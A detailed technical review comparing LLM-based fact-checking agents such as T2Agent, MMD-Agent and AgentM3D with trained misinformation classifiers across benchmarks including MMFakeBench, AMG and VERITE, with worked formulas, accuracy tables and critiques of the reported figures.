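On 100 stories from each collection, FactAgent reached 88 percent accuracy for PolitiFact, 83 percent for GossipCop and 75 percent for Snopes. Removing the web search or replacing the checklist with a majority vote among the tools lowered performance. A majority vote gives a grammar check the same weight as a contradicting news report.

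Li and colleagues also let the model choose which tools to use and in what order. This did worse than the fixed workflow on GossipCop, about the same on PolitiFact and slightly better on Snopes. The model tended to choose tools that examine the wording and underused the one that examines the domain. Li and colleagues conclude that expert design is critical, but the fixed workflow clearly won only one of three tests of 100 stories, which is weak support. A more certain advantage of the fixed workflow is that its steps are predictable and an editor who learns of a new warning sign can add a tool for it.

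MMD-Agent checks posts with pictures in a fixed order, first the text, then the image, then whether the two match. It searches Wikipedia for the people and things the text mentions, and it checks the image for content that conflicts with known facts. On the MMFakeBench test set, this method raised the macro-F1 of GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, from 48.8 percent with a single prompt to 61.5 percent. The open model LLaVA-1.6-34B improved from 25.4 to 47.7 percent.

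Liu and colleagues used the LLaVA model on their smaller validation set to measure how much each part of the method contributed to the gain. Splitting the question into three raised macro-F1 from 25.7 to 36.0, and adding reasoning and look-ups before each decision raised it to 49.9. Removing Wikipedia lowered macro-F1 to 43.8 and the F1 for untrue text from 37.6 to 18.0. But Wikipedia seldom covers minor news events and won't normally supply the date of a photograph. For the festival post, MMD-Agent would most likely find that the text was plausible, the picture was unaltered and the two matched well.

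Another weakness of a fixed order is that the first fault the system finds decides the label. If each check wrongly faults 10 percent of true posts, independently of the others, only 0.9³, or 73 percent, of true posts pass all three, and the system labels the other 27 percent false. Order also affects which type of falsehood the system reports. *T2Agent* reports reruns of MMD-Agent with GPT-4o in different orders. The macro-F1 was 0.614 in the usual order, 0.480 when the system started with the image and 0.448 when it started with the match. However, MMD-Agent never needs more than three checks, and a reader can immediately see which one produced the verdict.

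### Tree search: T2Agent

T2Agent tries to avoid a fixed order of steps by using Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo. It gradually builds a tree of possible thoughts and tool calls. It follows one sequence of these steps to an end, scores the result, and uses the score to decide which sequence to try next.

The first branches of the tree are three subtasks, which check whether the text is untrue, whether the image is false, and whether the two mismatch. The model assigns each subtask an initial weight based on the post. On each pass, the program selects a branch, has the model generate two possible next steps, and continues until it reaches an answer or a depth limit. The program keeps a record of failed attempts so that later passes can avoid repeating them.

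A language model then supplies two scores. The trajectory score, T, rates the quality of the reasoning and actions so far. The confidence score, S, rates how well the collected evidence supports the answer. The value of a finished line is

V = αT + (1 − α)S

with α set to 0.5. Both scores are ratings that the model writes in response to a prompt, on a scale from 1 to 10. They are not measured frequencies, and a fluent but mistaken line of reasoning can earn a high mark.

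To choose the next branch, the program computes for each subtask i

U(i) = V(i) ÷ (n(i) + 1) + C √(ln(n + 1) ÷ (n(i) + 1))

and selects the largest. Here n(i) is the number of visits to the subtask, n is the number of visits to its parent, and C, set to 2, controls how strongly the search favours neglected branches. The usual formula divides by n(i) alone, which makes the value of an unvisited branch infinite and forces the program to try every branch at once. Adding 1 keeps the value finite, so that an unpromising branch can wait.

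A published example shows the search at work. The caption says that Mitt Romney is announcing Paul Ryan as his running mate in front of the battleship USS Wisconsin, and the picture shows a speaker and a crowd. The first pass checks the match and answers "mismatch", but with a reward of only 0.2. Take 0.2 as the value of that branch, and suppose the initial weights for text and image are 0.3 and 0.1. With one visit so far, the values are

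match: 0.2 ÷ 2 + 2√(ln 2 ÷ 2) = 1.28

text: 0.3 + 2√(ln 2) = 1.97

image: 0.1 + 2√(ln 2) = 1.77

The agent checks the text next, as it did in the published run, where a Google search confirmed the announcement and the step received a reward of 0.8. On the third pass, the agent returned to whether the picture matched the text, looked specifically for a ship in the picture, and found none. This time the "mismatch" finding received a reward of 0.8, and the agent's search ended.

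According to the formula, the agent should have chosen the unvisited image branch on its third pass. With C set to 2, the second term is so large that an unvisited branch scores higher than almost any branch with one visit. The code may therefore count visits or scale the weights differently from the published equation, and anyone who reimplements the agent from the paper should check this.

The program closes a branch when a check finds no fault with high confidence, and it stops the whole search when a check finds a fault with high confidence. If neither settles the matter, it combines the subtasks. Let f(i) be the probability that subtask i reveals a fake. It equals the confidence S(i) if the answer was "fake" and 1 − S(i) if the answer was "real". For k completed subtasks,

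p(real) = [(1 − f(1)) × … × (1 − f(k))]^(1/k)

and the final label is whichever is largest: p(real) or one of the f(i).

Suppose the text seems sound with confidence 0.8, the image seems sound with confidence 0.7, and the match check returns "fake" with confidence 0.6. Then the values of f are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and p(real) is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.607. The post narrowly counts as real. If the match check's confidence were 0.65, p(real) would be 0.581 and the label would be "mismatch".

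The developers justify this rule by assuming that the subtasks provide independent evidence. If the evidence is independent, however, the probability that all three parts are sound is their product, 0.224, and the post would count as a mismatch. Taking the root prevents p(real) from shrinking just because the agent ran more checks. It also favours the verdict "real", so a user who worries more about missed falsehoods may want a different rule.

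On 1,000 posts from MMFakeBench, T2Agent with GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.759, against 0.614 for MMD-Agent. With the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the scores were 0.568 and 0.398. On that smaller model, better tools alone raised the baseline only to 0.413, while tree search with basic tools reached 0.535. A flexible order seems to have helped far more than the extra tools.

The search needed 2.28 passes per post on average, or 2.40 when the program chose the first branch at random. Each pass can include several thoughts and tool calls as well as the scoring. With GPT-4o, the model charges were nearly five times those of MMD-Agent. The early stop helps only with fakes, because the agent can call a post real only after checking for every kind of fault and finding none.

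### Choosing tools with labelled posts

T2Agent's full toolbox includes Google, Wikipedia, the TinEye reverse image search for dates, a forgery detector, a check for impossible scenes and a service that recognises people and landmarks. Too many tools can distract the model and waste calls, so the developers use labelled posts to choose a subset for each benchmark.

The 2025 preprint of *T2Agent* describes choosing the agent's tools by Bayesian optimisation, a way to search for a good setting when only a few trials are practical. The program first runs the agent with a basic set of tools on 100 labelled posts and records its score. A statistical model, the Gaussian process, then estimates how other subsets of tools would score and how uncertain each estimate is. The program tests the subset with the largest expected improvement over the best score so far, adds the result to its data, and repeats.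 The version presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 instead uses a simpler greedy search, which adds each candidate tool to the basic set and keeps it if accuracy rises.

Neither procedure changes any weights, but the labelled posts used for selection still determine which tools the agent has, and so what it can find out. If few of those posts pair an old photograph with a new caption, the date tool may not raise the score, and the agent will then lack the only tool that could expose the festival post. For MMFakeBench, the selected additions were Google Search and the recognition service.

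Labels influence the agent far less than they would a classifier, because they settle only a few yes-or-no choices. But 100 posts are a small sample even for that, since one extra correct answer raises accuracy by a full percentage point. If any of these posts also count towards the reported results, those results will slightly overstate the agent's accuracy. A buyer who expects a different mix of falsehoods should label posts of that kind and repeat the selection on them.

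FactAgent uses labels differently, through a domain tool that checks a database of web addresses that have published stories verified as real or fake. The tool can help catch fake stories from sites that have published them before, but it doesn't help with new sites, and it can count against a true story from a site with a poor record.

### Several answers per check: AgentM3D

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and in a fixed sequence of checks, one answer that happens to be wrong may decide the verdict. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) address this in *Agentic Mixed-Source Multi-Modal Misinformation Detection with Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* with AgentM3D, which keeps MMD-Agent's order of checks but can draw five answers for each check and select the best one.

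Let δ be 1 if a check finds a fault and 0 if it does not. The rule for running the three checks is

a(text) = 1

a(image) = 1 − δ(text)

a(match) = (1 − δ(text)) × (1 − δ(image))

where a check runs only if its value is 1. The text check always runs, and any fault ends the cascade.

A small reward model gives each of the five answers a score u, which is used to select among them. Developers train such models to rate answers in general, and the models tend to give high scores to coherent explanations even when the facts are wrong. AgentM3D therefore adds a critic's score q for the text and image checks. The critic is a prompt for rating how convincing the answer is, given the output of a logic checker for text or a forgery detector for images. The total score is s = u + q, or just u for the match check, where adding a critic slightly lowered accuracy.

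To limit the work, a planning prompt asks the model, before the cascade starts, whether the post is difficult enough to need several answers. The system used extra sampling for 69.1 percent of the MMFakeBench posts and 77.2 percent of a second test set, and relied on single answers for the rest. Jiang and colleagues found that removing this prompt made the system much slower without making it more accurate.

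The other device is early stopping. With the scores sorted from best to worst, the program calculates how far the best answer is ahead of the next few:

Δ(m) = s(1) − [s(2) + … + s(m)] ÷ (m − 1)

The program stops at the smallest m for which the gap Δ(m) exceeds a threshold. With scores of 1.7, 1.4 and 0.8 and a threshold of 0.5, the first gap is 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3, which is too small. The second gap is 1.7 − 1.1 = 0.6, where 1.1 is the mean of 1.4 and 0.8, so the program stops at m = 3.

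The published algorithm applies the early-stopping rule only after it has sampled, scored and sorted all five answers. The best answer is already known by then, so stopping saves almost no time. Yet Jiang and colleagues report that early stopping cut the running time significantly with little change in accuracy. Their code presumably scores answers one at a time and stops partway, but a reader could not reproduce this from the algorithm alone.

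The number of steps varies widely. A post that the planner considers easy and the text check finds false takes two main model calls. A difficult post that passes every check takes up to fifteen answers, fifteen reward scores and ten critic scores, in addition to the planner and the tools. True posts take more steps because they go through the whole cascade, and most posts in an ordinary feed are probably true.

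Jiang and colleagues compared the designs on the same open backbone, Qwen3-VL-8B. The second test set combines 900 posts from MOCHEG, VERITE and Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| System | MMFakeBench | Combined set |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 46.9 | 33.6 |
| T2Agent | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| MMD-Agent | 59.4 | 43.3 |
| MMD-Agent with best of five | 60.1 | 42.3 |
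| AgentM3D | 62.0 | 48.1 |

Extra answers alone made little difference to MMD-Agent's accuracy, raising it by less than a point on one set and lowering it by a point on the other. AgentM3D's small lead on MMFakeBench could be due to chance, since the test has only 1,000 posts, but its lead of nearly five points on the combined set is less likely to be. Removing the critics also hurt AgentM3D most on that set, so choosing better among the answers seems to matter more than having more of them. AgentM3D still relies on Wikipedia for outside facts and has no reverse image search.

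In the table, T2Agent is also five points behind MMD-Agent, although it was well ahead on the same benchmark with every backbone its developers tried. The tree search depends on the model rating its own reasoning, which smaller open models may do poorly, or the two teams may have set up the tools differently. Neither team's ranking reliably predicts how these agents would compare on another backbone.

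## Which is more accurate on the same test

When the test posts resemble the training posts, trained systems are usually more accurate than training-free agents. On AMG, the trained MGCA leads the best published agent by 16 percentage points. On VERITE, the agent DEFAME leads, largely because the trained systems it was compared with were trained on other kinds of falsehood. On MMFakeBench, the best systems of both kinds are within a few points of each other. These figures depend on the share of false posts in the test and on what the systems could look up. A few published scores also do not measure what they appear to.

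### The trained lead on AMG

*T2Agent* reports six-class results for three classifiers trained on AMG and for its own agent with three backbones. MCAN, like CAFE, is a trained network that combines text and image features. The last row shows the result of always answering "real".

| System | Trained on AMG | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGCA | Yes | 73.9 | 0.567 |
| CAFE | Yes | 63.8 | 0.467 |
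| MCAN | Yes | 61.2 | 0.461 |
| T2Agent with GPT-4o | No | 57.9 | 0.510 |
| T2Agent with GPT-4o mini | No | 53.8 | 0.499 |
| T2Agent with GPT-4.1-nano | No | 50.3 | 0.402 |
| Always "real" | No | 59.1 | 0.124 |

The last row follows from the class sizes, with 575 real posts out of 973. The program's recall for "real" is 1 and its precision is 0.591, which gives

F1(real) = 2 × 0.591 × 1 ÷ (0.591 + 1) = 0.743

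Its F1 for each of the five fake classes is zero, so its macro-F1 is 0.743 ÷ 6 = 0.124.

T2Agent with GPT-4o is therefore slightly less accurate than a program that ignores the post's content, but it is far more useful. It finds many of the fakes and often names the right type, and its macro-F1 is four times as high. Its precision, averaged over the classes, is slightly higher than MGCA's (0.608 against 0.566), but its average recall is lower (0.478 against 0.578).

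MGCA's lead in accuracy is too large to be a fluke. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the 16-point gap would be

√[(0.739 × 0.261 + 0.579 × 0.421) ÷ 973] = 0.021

and a rough 95 percent confidence interval would run from 12 to 20 points. Both systems judged the same posts, so an interval based on their answers to each post would probably be narrower.

The macro-F1 scores are less certain, because the fake classes have only 29 to 136 posts each. Based on a similar estimate from the class sizes, the margin of error on a difference between two systems is about 0.07 either way. MGCA's lead of 0.057 over T2Agent and T2Agent's lead of 0.043 over CAFE are both within that margin, so the claim that T2Agent beats two trained classifiers on macro-F1 is weakly supported.

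### The same models before and after fine-tuning

AMG's six classes may put an agent at a disadvantage. A classifier can learn from 3,532 examples how the dataset's builders distinguished an entity mismatch from an event mismatch, whereas an agent has to work from a description. *ExDR* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed this disadvantage by testing only whether models could tell if each AMG post was real or fake. It tested five open vision-language models as released, and again after LoRA fine-tuning on AMG's training posts. The middle column shows the untuned models with two similar, labelled training posts added to the prompt. All figures are accuracy percentages.

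| Model | Untuned | Two labelled posts in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5 | 71.8 | 84.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 60.4 | 69.2 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 59.1 | 83.7 | 85.9 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 66.8 | 69.4 | 85.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.0 | 72.8 | 86.0 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 17 to 27 points. Even the smallest fine-tuned models scored well above the best untuned one. All five fine-tuned models also outperformed MGCA, which scored 83.2 percent on the same two-class task, and CAFE and MCAN, which scored about 77 percent.

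Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from fewer false alarms. The published F1 scores are consistent with the accuracies only if they refer to the class "fake". On that reading, untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly flagged about 93 percent of the fake posts but wrongly flagged about 57 percent of the real ones. After fine-tuning, it correctly flagged about 96 percent of the fake posts and wrongly flagged about 24 percent of the real ones.

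Putting labelled posts in the prompt helped less than fine-tuning, adding 3 to 9 points for four of the models. LLaVA's reported jump to 83.7 percent is probably a misprint, because Ding and colleagues give an F1 of 67.7 percent for the same run. At 83.7 percent accuracy on this test set, the F1 for either class would be at least 75 percent.

Text-only tests gave similar results. In *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on ten datasets in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Bulgarian. Fine-tuning consistently did better, and small fine-tuned models often beat prompted models many times their size, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Among the prompts, a codebook with definitions and explicit rules usually did better than an instruction to reason step by step. Only three of the ten datasets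 concern fake news. The rest cover partisan slant, political leaning and harmful tweets, which are easier to detect from wording than falsehood is.

These two studies measure how much training improves a model that cannot search the web. They do not show that a fine-tuned model would beat an agent that can find the date of a photograph. The benefit of training also depends on the test material. When Ding and colleagues ran the same models on posts from another collection, the fine-tuned versions' average advantage fell from 21 points to 8.

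### VERITE: what the trained systems had learned

Braun and colleagues compare DEFAME on VERITE with two trained systems and with GPT-4o without tools. The columns show accuracy in percent. The first two each cover true pairs and one kind of false pair, and the third covers all pairs.

| System | True or out of context | True or miscaptioned | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | 78.4 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
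| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 74.1 | 76.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 70.4 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
| AITR (trained) | 82.7 | 51.8 | 58.0 |
| CHASMA (trained) | 74.4 | 59.3 | 52.1 |
| Always "false" | 48.9 | 50.0 | 66.2 |

AITR comes from *Similarity over Factuality* (2024), a paper on out-of-context images, and was trained on NewsCLIPpings, where every false pair joins a genuine news caption to the wrong photograph. VERITE's out-of-context pairs are of the same kind, and on these AITR scores 4.3 points higher than DEFAME. With 662 pairs, the margin of error is also about 4.3 points, so the lead is barely distinguishable from chance.

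AITR's training did not prepare it for miscaptioned pairs. Multiplying its three scores by the number of pairs behind each gives the number of true pairs it got right:

0.827 × 662 + 0.518 × 676 − 0.580 × 1,000 = 318

That is 94 percent of the 338 true pairs. By the same calculation, AITR caught 71 percent of the out-of-context pairs but only about 10 percent of the miscaptioned ones. It would most likely have accepted the post about the littered festival as true.

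CHASMA is the CLIP-based classifier from the paper that introduced VERITE, and is named after the method that produced its training data. That method pairs genuine images with false captions that people wrote, which is closer to miscaptioning, and CHASMA does better than AITR on miscaptioned pairs. Its 52.1 percent in the last column is probably its accuracy at sorting pairs into true, out of context and miscaptioned, where guessing would get about a third right. It cannot be a true-or-false score, because the same calculation would require CHASMA to have recognised 372 true pairs, and there are only 338. The gap between CHASMA and DEFAME on true-or-false accuracy is therefore unknown.

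DEFAME leads AITR by 25.9 points. Its backbone, GPT-4o, leads AITR by 20.7 points without tools, so it accounts for about four fifths of the difference. Searching and planning add 5.2 points over GPT-4o alone, or 3.9 over GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

This split may understate how much the tools contribute. Two thirds of VERITE's pairs are false, so a model that labels nearly everything false scores well. Assuming either false label counted as correct for a false pair, GPT-4o recognised only about half of the true pairs and DEFAME about 72 percent. The searches would then have helped in much the same way as fine-tuning did on AMG, by correcting cases where the bare model labelled true posts false. Part of the backbone's score could also come from memory of published fact-checks.

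DEFAME's result shows that an agent can handle both kinds of misused image without labelled examples. Neither trained system in the table had suitable examples of both kinds, so the result is not evidence that an agent beats a classifier trained on both.

### MMFakeBench in 2026

*MM-VeriAgent* has the most recent comparison on mixed-source posts. It compares general models that answered from a single prompt without tools, prompted agents, and two systems trained to detect misinformation, SCPO and MM-VeriAgent itself. The two-way task is to decide whether a post is real or fake. The four-way task also involves identifying whether the fault lies in the text, the image or the match between them.

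| System | Trained for the task | Two-way accuracy (%) | Four-way accuracy (%) | Four-way macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2Agent with GPT-4o | No | Not given | 75.3 | 0.759 |
| GPT-5.5, single prompt | No | 80.6 | 71.8 | 0.690 |
| MM-VeriAgent (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | Yes | 83.2 | 70.4 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, single prompt | No | 86.7 | 69.8 | 0.695 |
| SCPO (Qwen2-VL-7B) | Yes | Not given | 66.0 | 0.661 |
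| MMD-Agent with GPT-4V | No | 76.8 | 62.1 | 0.616 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, single prompt | No | 72.8 | 34.3 | 0.250 |

T2Agent's place at the top is uncertain because the systems were not all tested on the same posts. Liu and colleagues divided the benchmark into 1,000 validation pairs, meant for choosing settings, and 10,000 test pairs. *T2Agent* reports results on 1,000 validation pairs, while Liu and colleagues ran MMD-Agent with GPT-4V on the 10,000 test pairs. MM-VeriAgent was trained on 10,000 pairs and tested on 1,000. These sizes suggest that the two official parts may have been swapped, but the paper does not identify the posts. Even if two systems were tested on the same 1,000 posts, a difference of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, and T2Agent leads GPT-5.5 by 3.5 points.

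In the table, training more than doubled a small model's accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 34.3 percent of the four-way labels right from a single prompt. Giving it MM-VeriAgent's nine tools without training lowered this to 26.0 percent, apparently because it could not handle so many choices. Supervised fine-tuning on recorded tool use, followed by reinforcement learning, raised it to 70.4 percent with the same tools. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, reached 57.1 percent with these tools without training, and 65.2 percent with MMD-Agent's smaller set. An untrained agent therefore needs a capable backbone, and it may do better with fewer tools.

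In the two-way column, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 3.5 points more accurate than MM-VeriAgent, despite having no tools and no training for the task. Seventy percent of the benchmark's pairs are fake, so always answering "fake" would score 70 percent, and untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B is barely more accurate than that. Someone who only needs to separate real posts from fakes of this kind may gain little from an elaborate agent.

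The benchmark's real pairs probably make this separation easier than it would be in practice. Liu and colleagues took them in equal numbers from six sources: four newspapers and broadcasters, MS-COCO (a collection of captioned everyday photographs), and Reddit. A system trained on 10,000 such pairs can learn to recognise these sources, and a general model may already have been trained on some of the pictures and captions.

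Later models have overtaken GPT-5.5, the newest model in these comparisons, so the prompted systems' scores probably understate what an agent could achieve with a current backbone. The fine-tuned detectors' scores probably also understate what newer base models would allow, since most of these detectors still start from small open models from 2024 or 2025.

### Weibo and GossipCop

Researchers have long tested trained classifiers on the older social media collections, and they have now tested agents on them too. *MRAFnd* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves the five posts most similar to the new one from an unlabelled collection. A language model extracts recurring patterns from these posts, reading them first in one order and then in reverse. In two separate prompts, the model judges the new post using one set of patterns each time, and a third prompt settles any disagreement. MRAFnd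 does not search the web, so it depends on new false stories repeating the patterns of earlier ones.

MRAFnd with a LLaVA-1.5-7B backbone reached 84.8 percent accuracy on Weibo, 86.3 percent on the later Weibo-21 collection and 73.6 percent on GossipCop. Without MRAFnd, the same model scored 78.2, 80.3 and 68.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues compare MRAFnd only with systems they describe as zero-shot, but one of these, SNIFFER, was fine-tuned on different material.

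The comparison with classifiers trained on Weibo has to come from other papers. EANN reached 82.7 percent on Weibo in 2018 and CAFE 84.0 percent in 2022, so MRAFnd, which uses no labels, is about level with these older designs. Newer classifiers are more accurate. In *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) retrained nine designs on the same split of PHEME, a collection of rumours on Twitter. CAFE reached 81.6 percent and their own design, GAHR, 86.0 percent. If the order is similar on Weibo, MRAFnd is a few points behind the best trained classifiers.

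High scores are also easier to get on Weibo than on AMG. An older LLaVA model scored 78 percent on Weibo from a single prompt, while the newer LLaVA in the study by Ding and colleagues scored 59 percent on AMG's two-class question. One reason is probably that Weibo's official news items differ in style from its users' posts.

In the full GossipCop collection that Shen and colleagues describe, 16,817 of 22,140 items are real, so always answering "real" would give 76.0 percent accuracy, more than MRAFnd's 73.6 percent. But MRAFnd's macro-F1 of 0.725 is too high for a test set with that mix, where a system with 73.6 percent accuracy could not get above 0.717 even if it caught every fake. Zhang and colleagues must have tested on a sample with a larger share of fakes, and without knowing that share nobody can properly compare their GossipCop score with a trained classifier's.

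### Image–text claims at the 2026 FEVER workshop

FEVER is a series of workshops on automated fact-checking. Its 2026 contest used AVerImaTeC, a set of 1,297 real claims with images, and gave all teams the same fixed collection of evidence. As in AVeriTeC, the main score counts a verdict only if the system's evidence matches the annotators' closely enough.

*Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison in which only the model changes, running several models in the same pipeline on the contest's 152 development claims. The pipeline asks one question about the claim, retrieves texts and images, and passes up to ten pieces of evidence to the model for a verdict. A fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B labelled 71.1 percent of the claims correctly, against 69.7 percent for the untuned version, a difference of two claims. When the score also required matching evidence, the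 untuned version was ahead, with 36.7 percent against 33.6 percent.

Fine-tuning probably failed here because 95.3 percent of the training labels are "refuted", so a model can learn to give that answer with little regard to the evidence. The fine-tuned model recognised one of the four supported claims in the development set, and the untuned model recognised three. The contrast with the large gains on AMG, where about two fifths of the posts are fake, suggests that a training set needs enough examples of true claims before fine-tuning is worthwhile.

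The untuned Gemini 3 Pro did much better in the same pipeline, labelling 90.1 percent of claims correctly. However, *REVEAL* (Tariq and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) reports that 92.8 percent of the development claims are refuted. Always answering "refuted" would therefore score higher than Gemini on plain accuracy, but it would miss every supported claim, while Gemini recognised three out of four. With the evidence requirement, Gemini's score fell to 44.7 percent, so about half of its correct verdicts came with evidence that did not match the annotators' closely enough.

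On the test set, the Gemini version came second with 53.7 percent, just behind HUMANE with 54.6. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva's own system, REVEAL, scored 23.6 percent with an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about twice the official baseline's 11.4. REVEAL is an agent that chooses its next question based on what it has found, whereas the Gemini system runs every retriever on every claim. The Gemini system, with its stronger backbone and simpler plan, scored far higher than REVEAL, which agrees with the VERITE results on how much the backbone contributes to accuracy.

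### A checklist for a fair comparison

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by running the classifier and the agent on the same few hundred posts. The following points also help in reading a published table.

- Use the same posts for every system, and keep posts about one event on the same side of the split between training and test. Shen and colleagues did this for PHEME and trained each classifier five times. Accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.5 points, so a one-point lead from a single run means little.
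- Use the same set of labels. MGCA scores 73.9 percent on AMG with six classes and 83.2 percent with two.
- Check that a score's name means the same thing in every row. With two classes, macro-F1 can never exceed accuracy, yet *MM-VeriAgent* gives its own system a two-way F1 of 85.1 percent and an accuracy of 83.2.
- Give every system the same access to evidence. Braun and colleagues blocked the main fact-checking sites, while REVEAL adds words such as "hoax" to its searches and ranks fact-checkers' pages higher. Either choice can be reasonable, but the resulting scores are not comparable.
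- Work out what a program would score if it always gave the commonest answer, and ask for recall on true and false posts separately. A platform where nearly all posts are true needs to know the rate of false alarms above all.
- Name the backbone and its version, and test it alone with a single prompt. Without that row, nobody can tell what the agent's tools and planning contribute.
- Check whether the backbone could have met the claims or their fact-checks in training, and whether the classifier's training set contains near-copies of the test posts.

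## Whether accuracy holds on new topics, sources and dates

Detectors in use have to classify posts unlike those their developers had, a change researchers call distribution shift. Several trained classifiers that score near 90 percent on their own kind of post do little better than chance on another kind. Agents with a strong backbone model stay much more accurate on recent claims in widely used languages, because they can look up what the backbone never learned. Their accuracy still depends on what the web contains and which tools they have, and their scores on older test sets may partly reflect memorised answers.

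### How to test for each kind of change

| What changes | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | From hurricane photographs to election rumours | Keep all posts about an event in training or all in the test |
| Publisher | From Weibo users to news sites | Train on one collection and test on another |
| Language | From English to Urdu | Score each language separately |
| Date | From 2019 to 2025 | Train on older posts and test on the newest |
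| Forgery method | From edited photographs to a new image generator | Leave one method out of training |

A random split hides shifts in topic and date, because copies of the same rumour can end up in both the training and test sets. Shen and colleagues split PHEME by event but used the official splits of other collections where these existed, so those scores may still benefit from shared events. In *COMMUNITYFACT*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) held out the newest claims in each language and subject area, and kept all claims from one source post together. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) set up a cross-dataset test with three collections, training on one and testing on another.

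Moving to another collection usually changes several things at once, and the new collection may also be harder or have worse labels. Training the same model on the new collection is a useful control. If the model then scores much higher there, the shift caused much of the original drop in accuracy.

### Weibo classifiers on other sources

*MCFEND* (2024) includes this control, training six detectors only on Weibo posts and testing them on three groups: Weibo posts, items from Chinese fact-checking agencies, and Chinese articles matching English stories with known labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the detectors, with macro-F1 in brackets.

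| Detector | Weibo | Chinese fact-checkers | Matches of English stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAFE | 89.1 (0.891) | 58.6 (0.431) | 34.3 (0.335) |
| CLIP-based classifier | 89.5 (0.895) | 76.9 (0.503) | 50.0 (0.458) |
| RoBERTa, text only | 88.3 (0.883) | 12.4 (0.123) | 76.3 (0.539) |
| BERT, text only | 81.7 (0.816) | 83.0 (0.521) | 45.3 (0.407) |

Models that scored well on Weibo did not reliably score well elsewhere. RoBERTa and BERT are similar language models, but on the fact-checkers' items one scored 12.4 percent and the other 83.0 percent.

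This group consists almost entirely of one class. After training on all three sources, RoBERTa reached 93.9 percent accuracy on it but a macro-F1 of only 0.518. Those two scores are possible together only if the rarer class makes up about 6 percent of the items or less. The gap between RoBERTa and BERT therefore mostly reflects which label each model tended to give to unfamiliar text. BERT's macro-F1 is barely above the roughly 0.48 that always choosing the more common label would give.

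The labels in the third group are also imperfect. The researchers translated English headlines, searched Google News and gave the most similar Chinese article the English story's label. An article that debunks a hoax could therefore carry the label "fake". But wrong labels cannot explain most of CAFE's drop, because training on all three sources raised its accuracy on this group from 34.3 to 85.7 percent, while its accuracy on Weibo fell by less than two points.

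That result shows that examples from each source help, but a developer won't have any from a source that appears later. *MCFEND* tests this case with BERT-EMO, a detector that also uses the emotions in readers' comments. BERT-EMO had the best score on Weibo, 94.3 percent, but only 34.3 percent on the matches of English stories. When the researchers added the Chinese fact-checkers' items to its training data, accuracy on the matches, which were still unseen in training, rose to 60.2 percent and macro-F1 rose from 0.287 to 0.432. The detector was still poor, and its accuracy varied by about 20 points between runs. An earlier study, *Improving Generalization for Multimodal Fake News Detection* (2023), also found that detectors generalised better when posts on other topics and artificially altered examples were added to their training data.

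Chronological tests of trained multimodal classifiers are scarce. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) has related evidence from two general models, Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers tested them on 10,000 Reddit posts from each year between 2012 and 2019, half of them true. The older the test, the worse it predicted a model's accuracy on later posts. All the posts predate Gemma 3's knowledge cutoff, so the cause must lie in the posts, for example in their topics or visual style. Accuracy did not necessarily fall every year, but the test results went out of date, which is a good reason to prefer a small recent test to a large old one.

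### Shortcuts in the training data

A model learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with the label in its training data but doesn't make a post true or false. One example is the formal style of news agencies in the Weibo collection. Relying on this style raises a model's score on that collection but can cause errors on other data.

Some shortcuts use only the text or only the image. According to *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025), text-only methods can beat multimodal ones on COSMOS, a benchmark for out-of-context images. A text-only detector cannot check whether the picture fits the caption, so many of the answers must be predictable from the wording alone. Developers can test for such shortcuts by hiding the picture or the caption. If the score barely changes, the detector is probably not comparing the two.

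Papadopoulos and colleagues designed VERITE to block these shortcuts. The same image appears once with a true caption and once with a false one. An image-only detector must give both pairs the same label, so it gets one right and scores 50 percent. VERITE also reuses true captions with a wrong image, so text-only detectors also score 50 percent.

This balancing does not remove a third shortcut, the similarity between image and text. A wrong image often fits its caption less well than the right one, so a detector can catch out-of-context pairs by measuring the fit without checking facts. *Similarity over Factuality* is named after this problem. Its own detector, AITR, caught most of VERITE's out-of-context pairs but few of the miscaptioned ones, which reliance on fit would explain.

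*Truth over Tricks* (2025) describes a way to measure shortcut learning on 14 existing collections. It compares training data that favour a shortcut with a random training sample of the same size. Without this comparison, the effects of too little training data could be mistaken for shortcut learning.

### Ready-made detectors and scores below chance

*MM-VeriAgent* tested existing detectors, without retraining them, to find tools for its agent. For each type of falsehood in MMFakeBench, the test set combined 300 false posts of that type with 300 real ones. Guessing would score about 0.50, with a margin of error of 0.04. The paper compared the detectors with GPT-5-mini, a general model, working without tools.

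| Type of falsehood | Detector | Year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue text | Faking Fake News | 2023 | 0.35 |
| Untrue text | GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 0.63 |
| False image | UnivFD | 2023 | 0.31 |
| False image | GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 0.66 |
| False image | MVSS-Net | 2021 | 0.86 |
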